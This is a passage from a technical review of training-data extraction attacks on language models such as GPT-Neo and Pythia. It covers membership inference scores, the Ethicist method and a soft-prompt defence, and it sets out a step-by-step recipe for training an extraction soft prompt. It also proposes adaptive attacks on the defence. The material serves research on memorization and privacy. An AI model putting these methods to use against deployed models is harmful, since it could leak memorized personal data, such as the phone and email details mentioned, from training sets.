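If perplexity fails to tell right answers from wrong ones, a better score might succeed. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested eleven membership inference scores on 1,000 of the contest's passages. They generated 20 candidates per prefix from GPT-Neo 1.3B in six ways, mostly with the settings that had worked best for Yu and colleagues, and used each score to pick one candidate.

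The simplest of the eleven is the likelihood, the probability of the suffix given the prefix. Because all the suffixes have the same length, it ranks them in the same order as perplexity. The others adjust the likelihood. Min-K% averages only the least probable fifth of the tokens, on the theory that memorized text has no very improbable ones. ReCaLL measures how much the likelihood of the passage changes when unrelated text is placed before it. The lowercase score compares the suffix with a lowercase copy.

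The team also introduced a score called S-ReCaLL, which divides the suffix's loss without the prefix by its loss with the prefix. The score is high when the prefix makes the suffix much easier to predict. (The printed formula inverts this ratio, but the description in words fits the paper's rule that a higher score means more likely training text.) Suppose two suffixes both have a loss of 2 after the prefix. Without the prefix, one has a loss of 100 because it is an unusual sentence, and the other has a loss of 40 because it is a stock legal phrase. The two are equally likely after the prefix, but S-ReCaLL gives the unusual sentence 50 and the stock phrase 20.

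On the candidates from the automatically tuned settings, likelihood picked the correct suffix for 50.8% of prefixes, Min-K% for 51.0% and S-ReCaLL for 50.9%. The gap was also small on 15,000 passages, where S-ReCaLL reached 49.2% and likelihood 49.0%. The reward for high-confidence tokens, which had added 3.6 points in Yu and colleagues' experiment, was slightly worse than likelihood here, at 50.4%. Some scores were much worse, such as the lowercase score at 43.7%, perhaps because it is the same for every suffix without capital letters.

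The small differences between the scores are unsurprising. The model generated every candidate, so the wrong ones are also probable under the model, and nearly all the scores are calculated from the same token probabilities. Many wrong candidates are near copies of the right answer. Yu and colleagues print one failure in which the model reproduced a software licence word for word but placed a comment mark one word too late, and another in which it began the correct Creative Commons notice and then continued with a different clause.

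Sampling more than five candidates per prefix added little or lowered accuracy, depending on the score used to pick among them. With one candidate, the tuned settings produced the correct suffix for 45.0% of prefixes, close to greedy decoding. Selecting by likelihood raised this to 49.7% with five candidates, 50.8% with 20 and 51.1% with 100. With the lowercase score, accuracy fell as the pool grew beyond five, because each new candidate was another chance for a wrong suffix to rank first.

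The experiment also supports the explanation of the two baselines. Al Sahili and colleagues sampled from the ten most probable tokens, the same method that gave Yu and colleagues 19.5% and 37.0%. With 20 candidates it reached 46.5%, which fits a steady rise from one guess to five to twenty. The support is imperfect because another table in the paper gives 39.7% for what appears to be the same setting.

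### Deciding which answers to trust

An attack that answers for every prefix will be wrong whenever the true suffix is missing from the pool, however good the ranking is. On GPT-Neo, nearly half of the top answers are wrong, so Al Sahili and colleagues decided in a separate step which ones to accept. They took the highest-likelihood answer for each prefix, scored it again with each of the eleven methods, and accepted it only if the score passed a threshold.

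They measured the result mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every score threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, three correct answers might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

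For the automatically tuned settings, AUROC was 82.6% for likelihood and 87.9% for S-ReCaLL. With about 508 correct and 492 wrong answers, a threshold that accepts 5% of the wrong ones (about 25) would accept roughly 189 correct answers by likelihood and 208 by S-ReCaLL. With either score, nearly nine in ten accepted answers would be right, but the attacker would reject more than half of the correct ones. Keeping 95% of the correct answers would also let in about 257 wrong ones with likelihood, or about 207 with S-ReCaLL.

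S-ReCaLL probably helps more here than in ranking because the comparison is now between different prefixes. Some suffixes are easy to predict whatever comes before them, so their high likelihood is poor evidence that the model memorized them, and S-ReCaLL corrects for this. Other well-known methods did badly, including ReCaLL at 68.8% and Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, at 55.7%, barely better than guessing.

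Two checks make the result more credible. A classifier that used only the words of the answers, and not GPT-Neo, had an AUROC of 64.2% on the 15,000 passages, compared with 83.3% for likelihood and 87.5% for S-ReCaLL. The wording alone therefore identifies some correct answers, but most of the signal comes from the model. When the team scored the prefix and suffix together, the AUROC of likelihood fell from 82.6% to 70.0%. This makes sense because every prefix is real training text, so its probability is little help in judging whether the suffix is right.

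Finally, the team trained a model on all the scores using AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers. This raised the AUROC from 87.3% for S-ReCaLL alone to 91.3% on the same comparison, and the share of answers classified correctly from 78.4% to 80.0%. Al Sahili and colleagues doubt the combined model's practical value, because a real attacker rarely has enough answers marked right or wrong to train on. The objection also applies to the Delft classifier, which needed 14,000 passages with known suffixes, and it matters most for private training data.

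### Which stage loses more suffixes

Al-Kaswan and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both conclude that generation is the main limit. The best evidence is Al-Kaswan and colleagues' count of failures on 1,000 prefixes. For 331 prefixes, the model did not generate the correct continuation, and for another 171 it did, but a wrong candidate had a lower loss. Perfect ranking would therefore have raised the number of correct answers from 498 to 669, and any further gain would have required better candidates.

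The experiments with eleven scores show that no available score ranks candidates much better than likelihood, but a sizeable number of true suffixes could still have been sampled and not chosen. Al Sahili and colleagues do not report how often their pools contained the true suffix, so their 51% could reflect a failure to sample it or a failure to choose it.

Ranking also matters more under the contest's rules than the extraction rate suggests. In Yu and colleagues' tests, neither a lower temperature nor more beams changed the score at 100 errors. The Delft classifier apparently raised it without any additional correct suffixes. An attacker who needs a short list of reliable answers therefore benefits most from better ranking, though finding as many correct suffixes as possible requires better generation.

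Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, also call generation the bottleneck. They tried to fix it by using membership inference during generation instead of afterwards. At each step, their method takes the 20 most probable tokens and favours those that are much more probable under the target model than under a small reference model. They tested it on ordinary passages from The Pile, with prefixes of more than 100 tokens and suffixes of only ten.

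For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, greedy decoding reproduced 10.5% of the suffixes. Another 8.2% were near misses, in which exactly one true token was not the model's top choice. The new method recovered almost none of the suffixes with two such tokens. Averaged over seven kinds of text, it recovered about 9% of the near misses but failed on about 13% of the suffixes that greedy decoding had reproduced, so by a rough count it lost at least as many suffixes as it gained. Sampling ten suffixes or using beam search did not do significantly better on the near misses.

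All these methods start from the probabilities that the model assigns after the given prefix. If the true token ranks low at several positions, drawing more samples will rarely produce the whole suffix, which is probably why Al Sahili and colleagues' results level off at around 20 candidates. Changing those probabilities requires changing the input. The Delft team altered only the decoding, but it named prompt engineering and prefix tuning as possible ways to get more true suffixes into the pool.

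## One trained soft prompt used as an attack and as a defence

In a 2023 Association for Computational Linguistics paper, Ozdayi and colleagues at Amazon's Alexa AI trained two soft prompts that changed GPT-Neo's probabilities when placed before the input. One made the model reproduce more of its training text, which an attacker could use, and the other made it reproduce less, which a company that sells access to a model could use as a defence.

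### Training the attack prompt

An attacker with the model's weights and a set of known prefix–suffix pairs proceeds in five steps.

1. Create a prompt of, say, 100 vectors, each the same size as the model's word embeddings, and set them to the embeddings of random words.
2. Place the vectors before a known 50-token prefix and its true 50-token suffix, and run the model on the whole sequence.
3. Compute the loss on the suffix tokens.
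4. Adjust the vectors slightly to reduce that loss, leaving the model's weights as they are. Go through all the pairs 15 times.
5. Place the finished vectors before a prefix that played no part in the training, and let the model continue by greedy decoding.

Ozdayi and colleagues also tried computing the loss in step 3 over the whole passage. Prompts trained that way still beat plain prompting, but computing the loss over only the suffix worked better. They did not study why. The likely reason is that the attacker already has the prefix, so there is no need to train the prompt to predict it.

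For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a prompt of 100 vectors has 204,800 trainable numbers. Training such a prompt took 0.9 hours on average on a server with eight GPUs.

The test used the 15,000 public passages of the extraction challenge. The team randomly assigned 14,000 of them to training and 1,000 to testing, and repeated every experiment five times with a new split each time. The baseline was plain prompting with greedy decoding.

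### What the attack recovered

Plain prompting recovered 16.9% of the test suffixes from the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo and 45.0% from the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A trained prompt of 100 vectors raised these rates to 25.8% and 54.3%, gains of 8.9 and 9.3 percentage points. The baseline on the larger model had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points across the five splits, so the choice of test passages does not explain the gain.

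Longer prompts extracted more text until the extraction rate levelled off at about 100 vectors. The loss on the test passages did not rise during training, so the team ruled out overfitting as the cause of the levelling off.

On the larger model, the gain also grew with suffix length, from 5.3 points for five-token suffixes to 9.3 points for 50-token ones. This is consistent with a prompt that makes every token slightly more likely to be right, since small improvements accumulate over a long suffix. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) later trained the same kind of fixed prompt, with 50 vectors, as a baseline in *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, it lowered the average test loss per token from 0.202 to 0.133, so the typical probability of a true token rose from 0.82 to 0.88. Over 50 tokens, that makes the suffix about 30 times more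 probable.

Beam search increased the gain. With 150 vectors and 20 beams, the larger model produced 61.4% of the suffixes. The smaller model reached 28.3% with 100 vectors and 15 beams. Using more than five beams helped little.

The margin over greedy decoding makes the attack look stronger than it is. Sampling 20 candidates and keeping the most likely gave Al Sahili and colleagues about 51% on the same model, with no training. The soft prompt is only about three points better than that with greedy decoding, though it needs just one continuation per prefix, and about ten points better with beam search. Ozdayi and colleagues did not sort their answers by confidence, so their attack has no score at 100 errors. Some of the extra suffixes may be as hard to tell from wrong answers as the ones that a lower temperature added in Yu and colleagues' tests.

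The gain has held up on other models. Wang and colleagues found that the fixed prompt added 5.0 to 10.1 points on each of seven GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On GPT-Neo 1.3B the gain was 7.2 points, a little below the original 9.3, perhaps because they used half as many vectors. They also tested three StarCoderBase models, which generate computer code, on randomly sampled source files. Plain prompting recovered 6% to 9% of those suffixes, and the soft prompt added about one point. A nine-point gain should therefore not be expected outside the challenge's pre-selected passages.

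### Why success on unseen prefixes matters

Testing the prompt on passages it wasn't trained on helps to show where the recovered text comes from. Suppose the attacker trains the prompt on 14,000 other passages, places it before "My phone number is", and gets 555-0142. The number was not in the attacker's examples, so it must have come from the model's weights, unless the model guessed it. The prompt can only have supplied something useful for many passages, in effect a general cue to continue with memorized text.

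Guessing explains very little of the extraction, as the Delft team's results for GPT-2 showed. The prompt is useful because it is trained, not simply because it adds something before the prefix. When Wang and colleagues placed 50 arbitrary vocabulary tokens before the prefix, GPT-Neo 1.3B's extraction rate fell from 46.0% to 39.2%.

The argument has a gap, because a random split can put similar passages on both sides, such as two copies of a software licence that name different programs. A prompt trained on one copy could then carry some of the wording of the other. The effect is probably small, because plain prompting already does well on common boilerplate. Ozdayi and colleagues did not test for it directly, which would mean training the same prompt on GPT-2 with the same 14,000 pairs. If GPT-2's rate stayed near the 1.9% it reaches without a prompt, the prompt would be adding almost no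 text of its own.

It is also unknown what the cue consists of, because the team did not analyse the trained vectors. The vectors may substitute for the earlier context that the benchmark withholds, which would explain why the gain shrank when the attacker had a longer prefix.

The argument does not apply to a prompt trained on a single string. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer can take only a limited amount of information from a prompt. That limit does not prevent a prompt from supplying a 50-token target, because even a typed prompt can contain that much text.

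### Turning the prompt into a defence

The defence trains a prompt in the opposite direction. The model's provider takes passages from the training data and chooses a target loss for the model on them, called the threshold. When the loss on a batch is below the threshold, the provider adjusts the prompt to raise the loss, and when it is above, the provider adjusts the prompt to lower it, as in ordinary training. Training stops once the average loss over a full pass through the data reaches the threshold. The provider then places the prompt before every user's input.

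Without a threshold, training could keep raising the loss until the model produced nonsense. A loss of 1 per token gives the typical true token a probability of 0.37. At that loss, the model will almost never reproduce a full 50-token suffix but can still write normally. Ozdayi and colleagues set the first threshold slightly above the model's training loss and raised it in steps of 0.25.

The defence also takes little compute to train. Longer prompts gave no benefit, so the team used a single vector, which took 0.02 hours (a little over a minute) to train on the same hardware as the attack.

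To measure how much the defence harmed ordinary use, the team computed perplexity on 1,000 sequences from The Pile that EleutherAI had held out of training. They measured extraction with plain prompting. For comparison, they included the GPT-2 model closest in size to each GPT-Neo model.

| Model | Threshold | Exact extraction rate | Perplexity on unseen text | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
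| GPT-Neo 125M | no defence | 16.9% | 15.7 | |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 1.25 | 3.1% | 16.6 | 5.7% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 1.5 | 0.6% | 17.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 1.75 | 0.1% | 19.7 | 25.3% |
| GPT-2 124M | no defence | 0.4% | 30.3 | |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | no defence | 45.0% | 9.2 | |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.5 | 10.8% | 9.8 | 5.9% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.75 | 2.2% | 10.3 | 11.4% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1 | 1.0% | 10.8 | 16.9% |
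| GPT-2 1.5B | no defence | 1.9% | 17.2 | |

At the highest threshold, the defence cut extraction from the larger model by 97.7% and raised perplexity by 16.9%. A threshold of 0.5 cut extraction by about three quarters and raised perplexity by 5.9%. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 1 prevented the extraction of only about 12 more suffixes per 1,000 and increased perplexity by roughly another 5.9%.

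The vector mainly affects memorized text. On unseen text, perplexity rose from 9.2 to 10.8, which is a loss increase of about 0.16 per token. On the memorized challenge passages, the loss rose from roughly 0.2 to 1, an increase about five times as large. A loss of 1 is still far below the defended model's 2.4 on unseen text. An attacker who can see token probabilities might be able to use this gap to recognise training text, although the passages are partly boilerplate and would be fairly easy to predict even for a model that had not been trained on them.

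GPT-2 serves as a baseline because it was not trained on The Pile and so had no chance to memorize it. At a threshold of 1, the defended GPT-Neo 1.3B leaks less than GPT-2 (1.0% against 1.9%) and has a much lower perplexity (10.8 against 17.2). Ozdayi and colleagues conclude that the defence is useful to a provider. GPT-2 is a reasonable standard for extraction but too easy a one for perplexity, because the test text comes from The Pile, which GPT-Neo was trained on. The defence could have raised GPT-Neo's perplexity by more than 80% and still beaten GPT-2. The team acknowledges that it should also have measured accuracy on practical tasks.

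### How well the defence would hold up

The defence works only if users cannot get around the provider's interface, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the soft prompt. GPT-Neo's weights are public, so the defence could not protect it, and GPT-Neo has to be treated as a stand-in for a commercial model in this experiment.

For the same reason, Ozdayi and colleagues did not test the defence against their own attack, which requires the weights. That omission is reasonable, but they also left out stronger attacks that need only the interface. They tested one greedy continuation from a 50-token prefix, and an attacker who knew about the defence would try more than that.

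The attacker could use a longer prefix, since the undefended GPT-Neo can complete every challenge passage from a long enough one. The published results do not show whether one added vector can still prevent this. The attacker could also try repeatedly, which more than doubled the Delft team's success on an undefended model. More and colleagues found that combining results from several prompts, model sizes and training checkpoints increased extraction by up to two times, and removing duplicates from the training data did not prevent this increase.

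An exact match is also a narrow test of safety. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocks every verbatim copy of training text, but they still extracted memorized information with prompts that slightly changed the style of the text, and sometimes with the original prompts. The soft-prompt defence does better than such a filter in one respect, because its outputs were not just copies with one word changed. At a threshold of 1, only 12.8% of GPT-Neo 1.3B's output tokens were the right token in the right position, compared with 63.4% without the defence and 16.6% for GPT-2. But this measure would miss a copy shifted by a single token, and it does not detect paraphrase.

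The memorized text also remains in the weights. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Tulu 3, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, to prefer paraphrases of memorized passages when the system prompt read "Copying: No" and the original wording when it read "Copying: Yes". They then tested it on passages from the extraction challenge that they had not used in training, and measured how often its output shared more than half of the true continuation. The same weights gave a rate of 7.6% with "No" and 16.1% with "Yes". Before the fine-tuning, the rate was 19.9%, and telling the model not to copy lowered it only to 16.0%. A short input can therefore suppress recall without removing the memorized text, and an attacker would look for an input that restores recall.

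No one appears to have published such an adaptive attack on Ozdayi and colleagues' defence. Wang and colleagues reran only the original attack, as did Yang, Fok and Thing (2025) in *CoSPED*, which protects the model by editing its weights instead. *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a closely related design, a trained prompt meant to make a model with frozen weights forget chosen data.

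Work on other defences suggests that the trade-off in the table may be optimistic. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, argue that uniform interventions often harm predictions unrelated to recall. Their method corrects the model's internal activations only at positions where a detector responds strongly. On Pythia 2.8B it reduced exact reproduction from 52.9% to 6.9% and raised perplexity by 29.9%. This is a smaller reduction, with a larger rise in perplexity, than Ozdayi and colleagues report for a single vector placed before every input. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and test texts, and Zhang and colleagues did not include the soft-prompt defence in their main experiments.

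An adaptive test would be easy to run because GPT-Neo and the challenge passages are public. Anyone with suitable hardware could train the soft prompt in minutes, hide the model behind a simulated interface, and attack it with longer prefixes, repeated sampling and reworded requests.

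## Ethicist: a soft prompt trained with a smoothed loss

Ozdayi and colleagues trained their attack prompt to lower the average loss over the whole suffix and took the model's single best continuation as the answer. At the same conference in 2023, Zhang and colleagues of Tsinghua University presented Ethicist, which also places 100 trained vectors before the prefix. Its training gives extra weight to the suffix tokens that are least probable under the model. The attacker then samples 100 candidate suffixes for each prefix, gives each a confidence score, and uses the scores to choose which candidate to return and where to place it in the sorted list of answers.

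In the paper's opening example, the attack started from an email's header and recovered a signature block with a first name, an email address, and phone, mobile, pager and fax numbers. Signature blocks recur throughout an email archive, so this example is weak evidence that the attack could recover a number someone sent only once.

### The smoothing loss

Ethicist adds a second term to the ordinary training loss:

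total loss = (average loss over all 50 suffix tokens) + α · (average loss over the N suffix tokens with the highest loss)

If ℓᵢ is the loss of the i-th suffix token, given the soft prompt, the prefix and the suffix tokens before it, this is

L = (1/50) · Σ ℓᵢ + (α/N) · Σ ℓⱼ,

where the second sum covers only the N worst tokens. Zhang and colleagues set N to 5 and α to 0.7.

With these settings, every token has a weight of 1/50, or 0.02, and each of the five least likely tokens gets another 0.7/5, or 0.14. Each of these five therefore weighs eight times as much as any other token. The ordinary loss already favours unlikely tokens, and the smoothing term strengthens this tendency. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the true token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.75 for a token at 0.25 and only 0.001 for a token at 0.999.

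Yang and colleagues criticise the fixed N because it cannot adapt to changes in the loss during training. This is probably a small problem, because Zhang and colleagues reselect the five worst tokens at every training step. In a passage with eight weak tokens, the three left out at first get extra weight once the others have improved.

The choice of training passages may matter more. If the model has not memorized a passage, the loss still gives extra weight to the passage's five highest-loss tokens, which may be ones that no general prompt can make probable. The challenge data has no such passages, because GPT-Neo 1.3B can complete all of them from a long enough prefix. An attacker who took training pairs from ordinary web pages would have many unmemorized passages, and the paper does not test that case.

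Zhang and colleagues trained the prompt for at most 20 passes through their known pairs. Each experiment took less than 20 hours on one Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics card.

### Why one weak token matters

The table compares two invented suffixes of 50 tokens with almost the same total probability. One has a single weak token, at a position where a wrong token has a probability of 0.72, and the other has no weak tokens.

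| | One weak token | No weak token |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49 at 0.999, one at 0.25 | all 50 at 0.972 |
| Probability of the whole suffix | 0.238 | 0.242 |
| Average loss per token | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Average loss of the five worst tokens | 0.278 | 0.028 |
| Ethicist's total loss | 0.223 | 0.048 |
| Chance per draw, plain sampling at temperature 1 | 24% | 24% |
| Chance per draw, top-p sampling with p = 0.7 | 0% | 100% |

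The two suffixes have nearly the same ordinary loss, but top-p sampling can produce only the even one. At the weak position, the rival token's probability of 0.72 exceeds the threshold of 0.7 by itself, so top-p sampling discards every other token, including the true one, and can never produce the suffix. In the even suffix, the true token passes the threshold alone at every position, so every draw produces that suffix. Ethicist's total loss is more than four times as high for the suffix with the weak token, which pushes training to raise that token's probability.

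Real passages have weak tokens of this kind, often at a fact the context does not determine. Hayes and colleagues give an example where Pythia 12B continued a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player. Greedy decoding produced a sentence saying he competed in the 1984 Summer Olympics, but the training text has 1988. The output repeated the wrong year in the list of categories at the end and got nearly everything else right. Top-k sampling with k = 40 had a 9.09% chance of returning the true suffix.

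Zhang and colleagues justify the smoothing loss by arguing that a suffix with one improbable token is hard to sample even when its total probability is high. This holds only if the decoding rule removes less probable tokens or lowers their probability. Plain sampling at temperature 1 returns each suffix as often as its total probability implies, so the two suffixes in the table would each appear about once in four draws, and smoothing the losses without lowering their sum would gain nothing.

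Ethicist's own sampler does both, with p = 0.7 and a temperature of 0.8. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, and only two tokens are plausible at a position, the true token can be sampled only if its probability is at least about 0.34, and above about 0.66 it is the only token that can be. This sampler would therefore generate a suffix with 0.67 at every position every time, although the suffix's total probability is only about two in a billion.

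A real case from the conference version by Zhang and colleagues shows a similar gap. The prefix came from the sales terms of an online shop. The true suffix had a loss of 0.1412 per token, or a probability of about 0.00086, so plain sampling would return it about once in 1,160 draws. Ethicist's sampler produced it 74 times out of 100. A wrong suffix had a slightly lower loss, 0.1399, but appeared only 8 times. The least probable token in the true suffix had a probability of about 0.45, compared with about 0.1 in the wrong one.

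An attacker could avoid the problem by sampling without truncation, but this is usually less efficient. In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Tiwari and Suh (2024) calculated how many draws per passage different sampling rules need to recover more passages than greedy decoding. They used Llama and OPT models, and their datasets included the challenge's 15,000 passages. Nearly every rule needed 3 to 20 draws, but plain sampling on 50-token suffixes from The Pile needed up to 81.

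### Calibrated confidence

After drawing 100 suffixes for a prefix, the attacker can simply pick the one with the highest likelihood. This works reasonably well for comparing suffixes of the same prefix. Al Sahili and colleagues later found that likelihood works less well for ranking answers to different prefixes, because a stock phrase made of frequent words can be probable even when it is wrong, and a memorized list of names and numbers can be improbable.

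Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each suffix only with the other suffixes sampled for its own prefix. If the attacker drew suffix Tᵢ a total of rᵢ times and its likelihood is P(Tᵢ), its confidence is

C(Tᵢ) = rᵢ · P(Tᵢ) / Σⱼ rⱼ · P(Tⱼ),

where the sum runs over all distinct suffixes drawn for that prefix. The repeat count is in the formula because a sampler should return memorized text more often than other text. The table applies the formula to two invented prefixes, one from a common licence notice and one from an unusual document.

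| Prefix | Suffix | Times drawn | Likelihood | Count × likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence notice | A1 | 40 | 0.30 | 12.0 | 0.45 |
| Licence notice | A2 | 35 | 0.28 | 9.8 | 0.37 |
| Licence notice | A3 | 25 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.19 |
| Unusual document | B1 | 90 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.98 |
| Unusual document | B2 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Sorting by likelihood would put A1 far ahead of B1, but sorting by confidence puts B1 first, because the model has one clear continuation for the unusual document and three plausible ones for the licence notice.

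In the online-shop case, the formula gave the true suffix a confidence of 0.8919 and the wrong one 0.1030. The remaining 18 draws shared about 0.005. Choosing by likelihood alone would have returned the wrong suffix.

The formula counts much of its evidence twice, because under plain sampling the repeat counts would be roughly proportional to the likelihoods. The confidence would then be close to a normalized square of the likelihood, which pushes the scores towards 0 and 1.

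Zhang and colleagues say that the confidence can be read as the probability that the answer is correct, but their own figures do not support this. The average confidence was 0.95 for correct answers and 0.67 for wrong ones. Since about 63% of the answers were correct, the average over all answers was about 0.85, while a well-calibrated score would average about 0.63. One reason for the gap is that the formula leaves out every suffix the attacker did not draw, so if all 100 draws return the same wrong suffix, its confidence is exactly 1. The score is useful for sorting answers, but an attacker who took 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being right would probably be overconfident.

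### Results and ablations

On 1,000 test passages, Ethicist recovered 62.8% of the suffixes from GPT-Neo 1.3B. Sampling 100 suffixes from the same model without a soft prompt and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity recovered 51.3%. The score at 100 errors rose from 322 to 538, partly because Ethicist also ranked its answers better. Only 90 of its 628 correct suffixes came after the 100th error, compared with 191 of 513 for the perplexity method.

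Zhang and colleagues also tested partial versions of the attack. The trained versions are averages over three random seeds.

| Soft prompt | How the attack picks and sorts answers | Exact extraction rate | Score at 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Perplexity | 51.3% | 322 |
| None | Perplexity compared with a second model's | 51.9% | 374 |
| None | Perplexity compared with compressed size | 49.7% | 256 |
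| None | Perplexity compared with a lowercase copy's | 51.5% | 325 |
| None | Calibrated confidence | 50.9% | 380 |
| Ordinary loss | Perplexity | 60.8% | 446 |
| Ordinary loss | Perplexity compared with a second model's | 62.4% | 487 |
| Ordinary loss | Calibrated confidence | 61.2% | 524 |
| Smoothed loss | Perplexity | 62.3% | 475 |
| Smoothed loss | Calibrated confidence (full Ethicist) | 62.8% | 538 |

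Most of the gain comes from the soft prompt itself. Trained with the ordinary loss, it added 9.5 points to the extraction rate and 124 answers to the score at 100 errors. Ozdayi and colleagues had gained a similar 9.3 points on the same model with greedy decoding.

Smoothing the loss raised the extraction rate by a further 1.5 points and added 29 answers when the attack sorted by perplexity. When it sorted by calibrated confidence, the gains were 1.6 points and 14 answers. The gains in extraction rate are small, about 15 more suffixes per 1,000 prefixes, but they are larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.3 to 0.6 points.

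Yang and colleagues report almost the same effect on the same public data, a rise from 61.2% to 62.7% averaged over five runs. Over the first 30 suffix tokens alone, the rate rose from 65.9% to 68.9%. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of their numbers may not come from new experiments. Several other figures in their paper match Zhang and colleagues' to the decimal, including 58.7% for greedy decoding and 64.5% for beam search, even though Yang and colleagues describe a prompt trained with the ordinary loss.

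The ablations do not test Zhang and colleagues' reason for smoothing. If smoothing helps by keeping low-probability tokens above the sampler's cut-off, the gain should shrink under plain sampling at temperature 1 and perhaps under beam search. The published comparison uses only top-p sampling.

Calibrated confidence hardly changed the number of correct suffixes, raising the extraction rate by about half a point with a soft prompt and lowering it by 0.4 points without one. It mainly improved the ordering of the answers, which added 63 correct answers before the 100th error with the smoothed prompt, 78 with the ordinary prompt, and 58 with no prompt.

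Without a soft prompt, calibrated confidence scored 380, not far below the 405 that the Delft team's trained classifier reached on its own test passages. Unlike the classifier, calibrated confidence doesn't require passages with known suffixes. It also doesn't require the model's weights, only repeated samples and their token probabilities, so an attacker could use this part of Ethicist against a commercial service that returns full token probabilities.

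The best of the older ranking methods compares the target model with a second language model. It prefers suffixes that are much more probable under the target model than under the other, so it also discounts text that is generally easy to predict. Without a soft prompt, it did about as well as calibrated confidence. With the ordinary soft prompt, it found slightly more correct suffixes (62.4% against 61.2%) but sorted them less well (487 against 524). Its extraction rate equals that of the smoothed prompt with perplexity ranking, so a better ranking can raise the extraction rate as much as smoothing does. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a smoothed prompt combined with this comparison.

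Ethicist's lead over the baselines also held for models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and for prefixes from 10 to 50 tokens.

### Four ways to decode

Zhang and colleagues tested four decoding methods with the same kind of trained prompt. Two of them used sampling, both at a temperature of 0.8. Beam search kept ten partial continuations, and top-k sampling chose from the ten most likely tokens at each step.

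| Decoding rule | Exact extraction rate | Score at 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.7% | 471 |
| Beam search | 64.5% | 479 |
| Top-k sampling | 62.7% | 508 |
| Top-p sampling | 62.8% | 538 |

Greedy decoding did worst. So even with the soft prompt, about 41% of the true suffixes contain at least one token that is not the model's top choice.

Beam search recovered the most suffixes, 17 more per 1,000 than top-p sampling. It can often still find a suffix that contains one unlikely token if the tokens after it are likely. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives a counting argument for why beam search usually works on memorized text. For a 50-token suffix to have a probability of at least 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least about 0.87. At most nine of the tokens can rank below first,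 and at most two can rank below the top ten. Such a suffix is likely to stay in the beam.

Beam search ranked its answers poorly, however. It found 645 correct suffixes but placed only 479 of them before the 100th error. Top-p sampling placed almost as many, 475, when its answers were sorted by perplexity, so its advantage comes from the confidence score. Zhang and colleagues did not use that score with beam search because it relies on repeat counts, and a deterministic search returns each suffix only once.

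This obstacle looks avoidable. An attacker could take the answer from beam search and estimate the confidence from separate samples, or drop the repeat counts and compare the likelihoods of the ten sequences left in the beam. A variant of beam search in the 2026 paper returns up to 800 candidates with their exact probabilities under top-k sampling, using about as much compute as 20 ordinary samples. Zhang and colleagues tried none of these methods, which might have combined beam search's extraction rate with top-p sampling's ordering.

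Top-k sampling found as many correct suffixes as top-p sampling, but its score at 100 errors was 30 lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that top-k sampling draws improbable tokens more often, which spreads the samples over more suffixes and lowers the confidence of the true one.

The number of samples mattered less than the decoding rule. All the methods improved quickly up to 10 samples per prefix. Ethicist kept improving slowly up to 100 samples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more reliable repeat counts, but they consider the results with 10 samples satisfactory.

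### Suffixes that never appeared

For about 31% of the prefixes, none of the 100 draws was the true suffix. The true suffix ranked first for 63% of all prefixes and in the top three for 68%, so an attacker who can check guesses would gain about five percentage points by trying three answers instead of one, and almost nothing by trying more.

The Delft team had published the same kind of count for its own pools of 100 candidates, which it sampled without a soft prompt.

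| Outcome per 1,000 prefixes | Delft entry, no soft prompt | Ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| True suffix drawn and chosen | 498 | about 630 |
| True suffix drawn, another one chosen | 171 | about 60 |
| True suffix never drawn | 331 | about 310 |

The comparison is rough because the two teams used different test passages and samplers, and the Delft sampler probably produced more varied candidates. Still, the soft prompt seems to have added few suffixes that the untuned model could not already produce in 100 tries. Most of its gain came from making suffixes the model could already produce probable enough to be chosen over the wrong candidates. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the true suffix appeared in the pool without a soft prompt, which would settle the point.

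More draws would probably recover only some of the missing suffixes. A suffix with a 3% chance per draw appears at least once in 100 draws 95% of the time, so most of the missing ones must be less likely than that. Some have no chance at all, because at one or more positions the tokens ranked above the true one already add up to the sampler's 0.7 probability cut-off. Hayes and colleagues measured this limit for a milder cut-off, top-k sampling with k = 40. On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, Pythia 2.8B could produce at most 9.04% of the suffixes, however many times the attacker tried, compared with 1.3% under greedy decoding.

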